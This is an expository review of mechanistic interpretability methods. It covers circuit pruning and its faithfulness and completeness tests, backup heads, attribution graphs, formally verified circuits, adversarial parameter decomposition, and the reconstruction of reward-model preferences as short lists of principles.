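- **Minimality:** every part v makes a difference, so for some K, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense means that the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's, much like the sufficiency of an extract. Completeness is closer to mechanistic faithfulness because it compares how the circuit and the model behave when parts are removed.

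### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. They suspect the backups result from dropout during training, which rewards networks that still work when damaged.

A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit isn't rewarded for including these backups. The researchers tried a smaller circuit that left out both the backups and the negative name movers, which are heads that lower the score of the right answer. Its performance was within about 0.1 of the model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit is therefore better on both faithfulness and size. It may have matched the model so closely because the heads it left out push in opposite directions, so the effects of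 omitting them partly cancelled out.

The 26-head circuit did better than the smaller one on completeness, reversing the ranking. It stayed close to the model when the researchers knocked out random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers. The smaller circuit did much worse than the model in these tests. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit and the model, or 87% of the model's original score, so the larger circuit is incomplete too. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

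The study also left MLPs out of the circuit, but the researchers never knocked them out when testing it, so the 26 heads had the help of every MLP. In early tests, removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. Testing components one at a time can therefore make a group seem unnecessary even when the task depends on it.

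### Two heads, either of which is enough

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A version with two heads is enough to compare the main pruning methods. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 when "Mary" is the right answer, and the model's score is

a + b − ab

where a and b are the two outputs. The score is 1 if either head works and 0 if neither does.

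A greedy method removes one part at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the score unchanged. The order in which it tries heads A and B determines which one appears in the explanation. If it tries removing A first, the score stays at 1, so A is removed. Removing B would then lower the score to 0, so B stays. If it tries removing B first, it keeps A instead.

Either circuit is perfectly faithful, and minimal because its only head is essential to it. But neither is complete. If we knock out B, the circuit that contains only B scores 0, while the model still scores 1. Someone who relied on this circuit to disable the behaviour would remove B and find that the behaviour remained.

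Lowering the simplicity penalty doesn't help, because a circuit with one head and a circuit with both heads each have an error of 0 and differ only in size. The same was true in the loan example when the test included no self-employed applicants. Here, though, adding test sentences doesn't help either, as long as the two heads always agree.

### Greedy removal

ACDC, a widely used automated method from 2023, applies this greedy procedure to the connections between components, known as edges. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. For each edge, it replaces the activation with one from an altered prompt, such as a sentence with different names, and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge and tests the rest without it.

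Lowering the threshold keeps edges with smaller effects, but pruning would still remove the first of the two heads, because removing that head has no effect.

A greedy method may or may not keep parts that work against the output, depending on its test. If it checks only that the circuit still performs well enough, it will leave out a negative name mover, because the circuit performs better without it. A method that counts changes to the output in either direction can keep it.

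Greedy removal is also slow. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed ACDC at over five hours on 200 indirect-object sentences and edge attribution patching (EAP) at 21 seconds.

### Attribution scores

EAP estimates the effect of every edge at once instead of testing each one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score of an edge as

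(z′ − z) × gradient

where z is the edge's activation on the original prompt and z′ is its activation on the altered one. The gradient is the rate at which the loss (here, the negative of the performance score) changes as the input to the receiving component changes. Researchers can then keep the n edges with the largest scores, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

In the two-head example, the score changes with a at a rate of 1 − b. Since b is 1 on the original prompt, the rate is 0. EAP therefore scores A at 0, and it scores B at 0 for the same reason. It could drop both heads and leave a circuit that doesn't work.

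Hanna and colleagues developed a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. Suppose both heads' outputs rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps. The gradient for each head is then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so each head scores 0.4. Because EAP-IG gives both heads a nonzero score, it keeps both if the budget allows. If there is room for only one, the choice is arbitrary.

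On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and often much more so. On subject-verb agreement, EAP chose so many edges with nothing feeding into them that removing disconnected edges left its 100- and 200-edge circuits empty.

The researchers ranked edges by absolute score to include those that work against the output. They note that taking only the highest positive scores would produce a circuit that performs better but leaves out these edges. On a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", one version of EAP-IG found a circuit that matched the model fully, while circuits based on directly measured effects did not come close. Even with this ranking, the researchers suspect that the EAP-IG circuit matched better because it was missing some important negative heads. They also say that faithfulness doesn't guarantee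 completeness.

### Learned masks

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge while all the others are present. Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, instead selects edges jointly. It gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries its normal activation at 1, the activation from the altered prompt at 0, and a mixture in between. Training adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, while an L0 penalty pushes the number of edges kept towards a target. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

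The method produces small and accurate circuits. On the indirect object task, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with fewer than half as many edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a much larger Meta model, it found a circuit with 1,041 of 3.9 million edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. It also exactly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers that the researchers had compiled from programs. This is good evidence that pruning can find the right mechanism, although compiled programs probably contain few redundant parts.

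The L0 penalty favors keeping just one of the two heads, and the random starting values of the masks could determine which. Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their method from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful, but a typical pair shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either circuit. The researchers infer that some components may be vital and others redundant.

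They also compared removing single edges from the circuit with removing them from the model. Edges that were important to the model were also important to the circuit. But removing some edges that had no effect on the model did affect the circuit, though much less. We would expect this if the circuit lacked the model's backups, an explanation the researchers mention. They advise checking any conclusion from a circuit on the full model.

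Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, add a penalty for incompleteness. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks for edges and for individual weights, and minimizes

faithfulness loss + λ_c × completeness loss + λ_s × size

The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model, without the circuit, performs no better than chance. If the circuit contains only A, the rest of the model still contains B and can produce the answer, so the loss is high. Adding B to the circuit removes this loss, and the method will keep both heads if the reduction in loss is greater than the penalty for a second head. The completeness loss resembles the complement predictor that researchers use to stop extracts from leaving out evidence.

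### Patching and true removal

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning usually overwrite the activations of parts outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt, instead of deleting those parts. Researchers call this patching. Later parts of a network may depend on an earlier part's typical output, so setting that output to zero can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues used averages for a similar reason.

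Yu and colleagues argue that patching is too lenient a test and that a circuit should work when the rest of the model is actually removed. They measured accuracy on three tasks, first for the circuit alone and then for the rest of the model, setting the removed parts to zero each time. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Task | ACDC circuit | Model without ACDC circuit | DiscoGP circuit | Model without DiscoGP circuit |
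|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2 | 54.6 | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| Indirect objects | 51.6 | 50.6 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Factual questions | 0.1 | 5.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |

By itself, ACDC's indirect-object circuit did no better than guessing between the two names, which gives 50% accuracy. DiscoGP kept more heads in the early layers and all of the MLPs, which earlier studies of this task had largely ignored. The comparison isn't quite even, because DiscoGP trained its circuits under true removal, while ACDC chose its circuits by patching.

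The indirect-object row also shows a weakness in the completeness test. ACDC's circuit failed on its own, and the rest of the model failed without it. A circuit may therefore lack something the task needs even if the rest of the model fails without it, since splitting a network may break both parts.

To explain ACDC's failure, Yu and colleagues compared activations before and after patching. On the indirect-object task, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.943 when the replacement was an average, 0.996 when it came from another example, and 0.597 when it came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that patched parts may still pass on much of the information needed for the task.

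This is plausible, but high similarity alone doesn't establish it. An altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the activations should be similar even if the small remaining difference is what identifies "Mary". Patching finds the parts that distinguish one answer from another while the rest of the sentence is handled as usual, whereas true removal finds parts that can do the whole task alone. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second, so claiming that a circuit "performs the task" means little without specifying what was done to the rest of the model.

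### Thresholds for attribution graphs

Researchers who use transcoders prune a different kind of circuit, called an attribution graph, which shows how latents contributed to one answer on one prompt. Each edge's strength is proportional to the activation of the latent it starts from, with attention patterns held constant. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

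In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models write, manage and read a memory of facts about a user. For each prompt, they kept the 4,096 most influential latents, then pruned the graph to the smallest one that retained 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

Suppose 1,000 latents in a graph influence an answer. One hundred of them have 0.8% of the influence each, and the other 900 share the remaining 20%. Pruning with an 80% threshold removes all 900. They might be noise, or they might together form a second route to the answer in which no single latent has much influence.

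A dormant backup is missing from the graph even before pruning. A latent that becomes active only when another fails has an activation of 0 on the original prompt, so all its outgoing edges have strength 0, and lowering the pruning threshold would not reveal it. To find it, researchers would have to knock out the main latents and trace the graph again.

The graph also leaves out any influence that works by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt had already supplied the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect the word mainly affected where the model attended, which the method doesn't explain.

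Mao and colleagues then summarized the graphs by the latents that recurred across prompts, and tested the top ten. They compared how much the probability of the model's answer fell when they removed these latents with how much it fell when they removed random ones from the same layers. For writing facts, the difference was 0.697 in a Qwen-3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.224 in one with 8 billion. Removing the top 100 barely changed the difference for the smaller model (0.721) but raised it to 0.358 for the larger one. The larger model seems to spread the computation over more latents, so a short list captures less of it.

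In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, removing the top ten latents for writing or reading had no detectable effect. But the full memory system still answered 34% of questions correctly with this model, and the researchers had traced only prompts it handled correctly. Other components must have produced those correct answers, perhaps many weak latents or the attention heads that the method holds fixed. Mao and colleagues therefore define "no detectable signal" as applying only to the pathway they traced.

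### What a proof can guarantee

Another weakness of pruned circuits is that researchers usually check them on a limited sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) address this by removing a part only if software can prove that the circuit's output will stay within a set distance of the model's output over a continuous range of inputs.

They tested this on small image classifiers for four tasks, including recognizing digits and traffic signs. Circuits chosen by ordinary sampling agreed with the model across the whole range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits did so in 100% of cases, though they were only slightly larger on all four tasks. But finding a proven circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and current proof software can't handle the largest models.

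Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, removing at least one particular part breaks faithfulness.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part does.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of parts does.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit of all.

A circuit can break when any single part is removed and still not be subset-minimal. Suppose the correct output is y, and a circuit XORs the outputs of three parts, one that outputs y and two that both output x. The two copies of x cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any single part breaks it, but removing both copies of x leaves a circuit that works. Greedy removal can therefore stop at the three-part circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy removal will reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never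 makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds.

None of these grades of minimality requires an explanation to be complete. In the two-head example, A alone is cardinally minimal if B is fixed at 0, so an incomplete explanation can meet the strongest grade.

But another of their guarantees could help. It requires the circuit to stay accurate when the parts outside it take any values they can have over a range of inputs. Suppose the range includes sentences where "Mary" is wrong and both heads output 0. If we set B to 1 in one of these sentences, as it would be where "Mary" is right, the circuit containing only A gives 1 instead of 0, so it fails and the method has to keep both heads. This works only if the range is wide enough to include both kinds of sentence.

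Hadad and colleagues' algorithm for finding the smallest circuit could also expose redundancy. It searches for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Here the smallest blocking set consists of heads A and B. The researchers use blocking sets only to find small circuits, but reporting this set alongside the circuit would show readers that either head is enough.

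### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a living thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour.

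They then removed the whole circuit from each model and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.1% of the behaviour in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement recovered at most 5.6%. Removing any other set of 20 edges that they tried did much less damage. Repeating the original search with different samples of sentences gave circuits that shared 80% to 100% of their edges.

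This is fairly strong evidence that these models have no compact, separate backup for the task, and counts against the idea that small circuits always omit one. Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might still exist if it is spread over very many edges or would show up only with different data or a different measure of success.

The test may also have removed too much to find backups like those in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues knocked out only the name movers, leaving intact the earlier heads that the backups also relied on. Punzo and colleagues removed edges from every stage. One of the most important edges was the connection from the input to the first MLP, which a backup might well need too. Removing only the late components, one group at a time, would be a better test for backups that share the same early steps.

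Their circuits were also incomplete in another way. When the researchers changed the sentences and switched the answers from common nouns to proper nouns, such as people's names, the full models were still right 84% to 94% of the time. The original circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time, so the models must have been using parts that the pruning method had removed because the original task didn't require them.

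## Decomposing a network's weights under an adversarial test

A pruned circuit consists of whole attention heads, MLPs and connections, but a mechanism may use only part of a head or be spread over several. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and looks for the fewest that the network needs on each input. It is meant to find a short description while excluding short descriptions that give the right outputs by the wrong steps.

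### Parts that add up to the weights

A network's weights form one long list of numbers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced the approach in January 2025, treats a mechanism as another list of the same length. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps across several layers. Subtracting the right list from the weights should remove that fact without changing the output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

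The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains a set of these lists, or components, to add up to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the k components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the output on their own. A simplicity penalty favors components whose weight matrices have low rank, so they respond to only a few independent directions in the activations.

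This method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But the k components might learn to produce the right outputs through a different computation, so in some experiments the researchers also trained them to match the network's internal activations.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes several practical problems with this method. Every component needs as much memory as the whole network. The method works only within a narrow range of settings, and one of them, k, isn't known in advance for a real model. Gradients can also be a very poor measure of importance, as when two redundant heads each get a gradient of zero.

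### Removing parts at random

Their replacement, from June 2025, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, V, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

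A second network predicts the causal importance, g, of each subcomponent on each input. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, removing any amount of it should make no difference to the output. To check this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.6, for example, gets a mask somewhere between 0.6 and 1. Training keeps the masked network's output close to the original's, while a penalty on the sum of gᵖ pushes the importances towards 0.

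Unlike some penalties on activations, this penalty doesn't reward splitting a part in two. If an SAE splits a latent with an activation of 1 into two identical latents at 0.5, the sum of squared activations falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the method splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both, and each has an importance of about 1, so the penalty doubles.

### One component for every input

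*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in April 2026, uses a counterexample to show why it matters how a method removes parts. The counterexample has one invented component for each input x in the data. This component makes the network give its usual output on x, and it has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component equals the network's weights minus all the invented components and has an importance of 0 on every input.

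The result is a lookup table of the data, even though it adds up exactly to the network's weights, reproduces every output and needs only one component per input. Someone could build it without looking inside the network, and it would be no use on new inputs. It is like the memorized datapoint in Olah's transcoder, but for every input.

Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 3) and (1, 2) becomes (2, 6). The true decomposition has one rank-one part for doubling and one for tripling, and the layer needs both parts to process either input.

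A lookup table needs only one part per input. Part P multiplies the first input by 2 for the first output and by 3 for the second, which is right for (1, 1). Part Q multiplies the first input by 2 and by 6, which is right for (1, 2). The leftover, R, is whatever must be added to P and Q to give the true weights. On the input (1, 1), only P counts as important, and the outputs are:

| Parts left in | Output | Correct? |
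|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 3) | Yes |
| P, Q and R | (2, 3) | Yes |
| P and Q | (4, 9) | No |
| P and R | (0, −3) | No |

If a method removes all the unimportant parts together, the lookup table passes the test and beats the true decomposition, because it uses one part per input instead of two. The lookup table fails if the output has to stay correct with any combination of Q and R removed. The true decomposition passes this stricter test, because on (1, 1) it has no unimportant part to remove, and on (1, 0) removing the tripling part changes nothing.

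The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If P explains one input and Q explains the other, a network containing both parts should work on either input, but in this example it maps (1, 1) to (4, 9).

The test also finds parts that cancel each other out. If one part raises an answer's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score, so the test counts both as important. A circuit search that measures only the final score could drop the pair, as may have happened with the smaller indirect-object circuit.

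### Searching for the worst combination

A network with thousands of subcomponents has too many combinations to test, and random masks can miss the most damaging combinations. When the team trained a decomposition with random masks alone, a deliberate search found masks that made its outputs worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in training. One optimizer adjusts the values of r to maximize the error, while another adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it.

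The full objective has five terms. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. W′ is the set of masked weights, and n_c is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all the text in a batch.

| Term | Formula | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | D(f(x, W), f(x, W′)), worst masks found | Outputs that change under the most damaging removals | 0.5 |
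| Random-mask error | D(f(x, W), f(x, W′)), random masks | Outputs that change under typical removals | 0.5 |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ | Needing many subcomponents at one position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n_c) | Needing one subcomponent at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Mean of (W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ)² | Weights that no subcomponent accounts for | 10,000,000 |

The leftover always has an importance of 0, so the search can remove or keep it. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the importance penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

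The team added the frequency term after noticing subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Suppose two mechanisms are each needed at four positions in a text, and never at the same position. The importance penalty is 8 whether they share a subcomponent or have one each. The frequency penalty is 25.4 (8 × log₂ 9) if they share one and 18.6 (2 × 4 × log₂ 5) if they don't. The researchers justify this term by description length, because a part the network uses more often has to be described more precisely to keep the total error down.

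An unlimited search would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused parts each add noise to a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. These cancel out, but a search could remove all the negative ones and raise the score by 0.5. The team doesn't want to call all 100 parts important because of this, so when it evaluates a decomposition, it makes the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. This favors masks that expose a systematic fault over masks tuned to the noise in one text.

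### Results on a small language model

The team split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when different parts of the decomposition replace its weights. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

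| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

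The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means the 205 subcomponents leave out much of what the model learned later. The team could easily have improved the results in the last four rows by training for them directly, but a lookup table would do well on those measures too.

The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore very important. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much a decomposition needs. They suggest it should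 at least withstand the removals people are likely to try in practice.

There is better evidence that VPD avoids producing ever narrower parts. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently). By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, which is a sign of feature splitting.

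The team also compared smaller and larger versions of each method. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This comparison may make VPD look better than it is, because VPD's directions match poorly even between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The average similarity of the best-matching directions between such runs was about 0.5 for VPD and 0.81 for standard per-layer transcoders.

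VPD was also less sensitive to how the team tested it. Some transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output raised the loss by about 0.2 when each one received the original model's activations, but by about 3 when they received activations containing one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests.

### Fourteen parts or 158

One prediction provides the clearest case for adversarial removal. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The team searched in two ways for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction.

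When the search removed everything outside the set, 14 subcomponents were enough. But these 14 failed completely when an optimizer could put back harmful combinations of the other parts. When the set had to work despite such combinations, the search kept 158. The search that found the smaller set used twice the size penalty, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because an adversarial search with the same high penalty kept 162 on a very similar prediction.

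In the model itself, removing the subcomponents that write the second attention layer's output cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When they were removed from the larger set, the probability was 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed near 1 under ordinary masks. Someone relying on the ordinary test would therefore have concluded that the model didn't need these subcomponents.

For "The prince lost", ordinary removal found another small set, six subcomponents that predict "his". They also predict "his" after "The princess lost", where the full model predicts "her". The six may represent a default that the model overrides after a female noun, but they don't include the override.

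### Editing the model

If a subcomponent is a real part of the mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. The team chose one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but fine-tuning did better with enough examples. The team trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix, to produce the "o" and leave other predictions alone. With ten examples, the adapters disrupted other predictions less than the hand edit did in the surrounding text, but not in text elsewhere. With 947 examples, they disrupted predictions less in both. The researchers say they picked a favorable task and used the first editing technique they tried. The edit needed no training examples, whereas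 the team had used the subcomponent to find examples for the adapters. But because the edit overwrote the subcomponent's write direction, it tested whether the subcomponent detects emoticons, not whether the original write direction had the right effect on the model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report a stronger test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version of the method decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs and groups everything else into one large remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer model, using two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They then swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one specific to each line. After the swap, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on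 most other text hardly changed.

The training objective did not reward successful exchanges of this kind, so their success is good evidence that the subcomponents read and write the right things. The researchers tried only two pairs, and both worked. They point out that short memorized phrases are an easy test case.

Their results also show how much a short description depends on the data. When they decomposed the four-layer model using only the same two lines, they found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on those lines. One reason is that two parts always active together on such narrow data can merge into one, although they may do separate jobs on other data.

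### Backups can still disappear

Adversarial removal doesn't solve the problem of redundant parts. In the two-head model whose score is a + b − ab, either head is enough. If a decomposition marks A as important and B as unimportant, the score with A in place is 1 + b − b, which is 1 whatever happens to B. The decomposition passes the test with no error, and its importance penalty is lower than if it marked both heads as important.

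Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy model they had trained to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do the job alone. They removed subcomponents one at a time, both from the full model and from the set the method had marked as important. Many removals did harm only in the smaller set, a sign that the full model had a backup the method had left out. They found no sign of omitted backups for the two lines of Python, but some for a decomposition of how the four-layer model handles CSS, a language for styling web pages.

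### A rival method on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone can't show which one the model uses. In their method, each part of the weights turns on and off together with a sparse feature of the activations, and the parts have to directly reconstruct the matrix's output.

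They compared this method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

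They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature. With VPD, this was no more precise than removing random parts, while with their own method it was about three to seven times as precise.

These results raise serious doubts about whether VPD works on larger models. On the four-layer model, VPD's subcomponents had done about as well as standard transcoder latents on a similar test, once the team ignored very low importances. Cao and colleagues also tried ignoring low importances, but VPD still scored near chance on the two larger models. VPD needs extensive tuning for each new model, which could account for some of the gap. The rival method leaves out adversarial removal, so its scores don't show that it would reject a lookup table. When the researchers tested VPD's removal losses, the effects were mixed or negative.

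### Which description to minimize

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find short descriptions of a network's activations, and VPD to find short descriptions of the weights the network uses on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation instead. The VPD team calls its measure a proxy. It has no reason to think that the best way to make subcomponents simple is to limit their rank and frequency, and it knows of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

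The two kinds of description can differ even in one neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where one subcomponent supplies a, another supplies b, and each value is either 0 or 1. The neuron is active only when both are 1. A list of the two subcomponents accounts for the weights that supply a and b but leaves out the rule for combining them. The team's graphs have the same limitation, because they show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them.

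Even for weights alone, the shortest description depends on its purpose. To explain a single input, researchers have to state every matrix that it uses. To explain a large dataset, they can state all the parts once and then list which ones each input needs. When the team groups subcomponents into larger components, it adds the two costs:

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in that group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name a group, and α sets the weight given to describing its contents.

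Suppose there are about 10,000 groups, and two subcomponents are equally common and occur together half the time. Merging them reduces the total description length only if α is below about 6.6. Researchers therefore have to choose a value for α that determines whether two parts count as one mechanism, even though the two-part code was supposed to make a similar choice, that of λ, unnecessary. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because it could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

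## Short lists of principles as explanations of reward models

A reward model is a network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use its scores to train language models, so a strange preference in the reward model can spread to every model trained with it. Because the score is a single number without reasons, people want a brief account in words of what raises it. Most methods that produce such an account limit the number of principles or reasons in it.

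Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the standard loss for one pair as

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse responses, r is the score, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the better response scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

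A list of principles can describe either the human choices or the reward model trained on them, and the two may differ. Suppose people choose accurate answers, accurate answers tend to be longer, and the reward model learns to reward length. The principle "prefer accurate answers" would then explain the human choices well but the model poorly.

### Compressing choices into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), the best-known method of this kind, explains the data. It looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. This reverses Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback by following a written list of principles, or constitution. ICAI derives the list from the feedback.

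For each pair, a language model first proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. ICAI ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n. By default, it also drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs.

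These rules favor broad principles over rare exceptions. Out of 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 60 and is right on 33 scores 6. A principle that applies to only five and is right on all of them scores 5, and the 10% rule would remove it anyway, even if those five were the only pairs about medical emergencies.

The best evidence for ICAI comes from data with every label reversed, where the language model's own preferences don't help it predict the choices. With a list derived from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the choices in new pairs, compared with 27% without a list. With 324 training pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. The lists clearly contained information about the choices. On the original labels, however, GPT-4o did about as well without a list, so high accuracy there is little evidence that the list explains anything.

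Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are lossy and that several lists may fit equally well. They also don't claim that the annotators used the principles. A list of principles can still expose a problem in the data. On one dataset, the principle of preferring the response with a numbered list correctly predicted the annotators' choice 73% of the time when it applied. A developer would want to know this whatever the annotators' reasons were.

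### One list, several answers

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), who include two of ICAI's creators, raise the more basic objection in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions. Suppose a list favors accuracy, brevity and friendliness, and one response is more accurate while the other is briefer and friendlier. Giving each principle one vote picks the second response, while putting accuracy first picks the other. A language model acting as judge might pick either, depending on the question.

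They ran ICAI on three datasets with six language models, chose 30 principles each time, and applied the same lists in several ways. ICAI+ is their improved version. The table gives average percentages on new pairs.

| How the list is applied | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
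| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original ICAI lists, the judge and the majority vote disagree on about 27% of pairs. Only one of them can be right on each of these pairs, so the accuracies imply that the judge is right on about 15% of all pairs and the majority vote on about 11%. The judge is evidently using rules that aren't on the list, such as which principle matters more in a given case, and those rules account for part of its accuracy.

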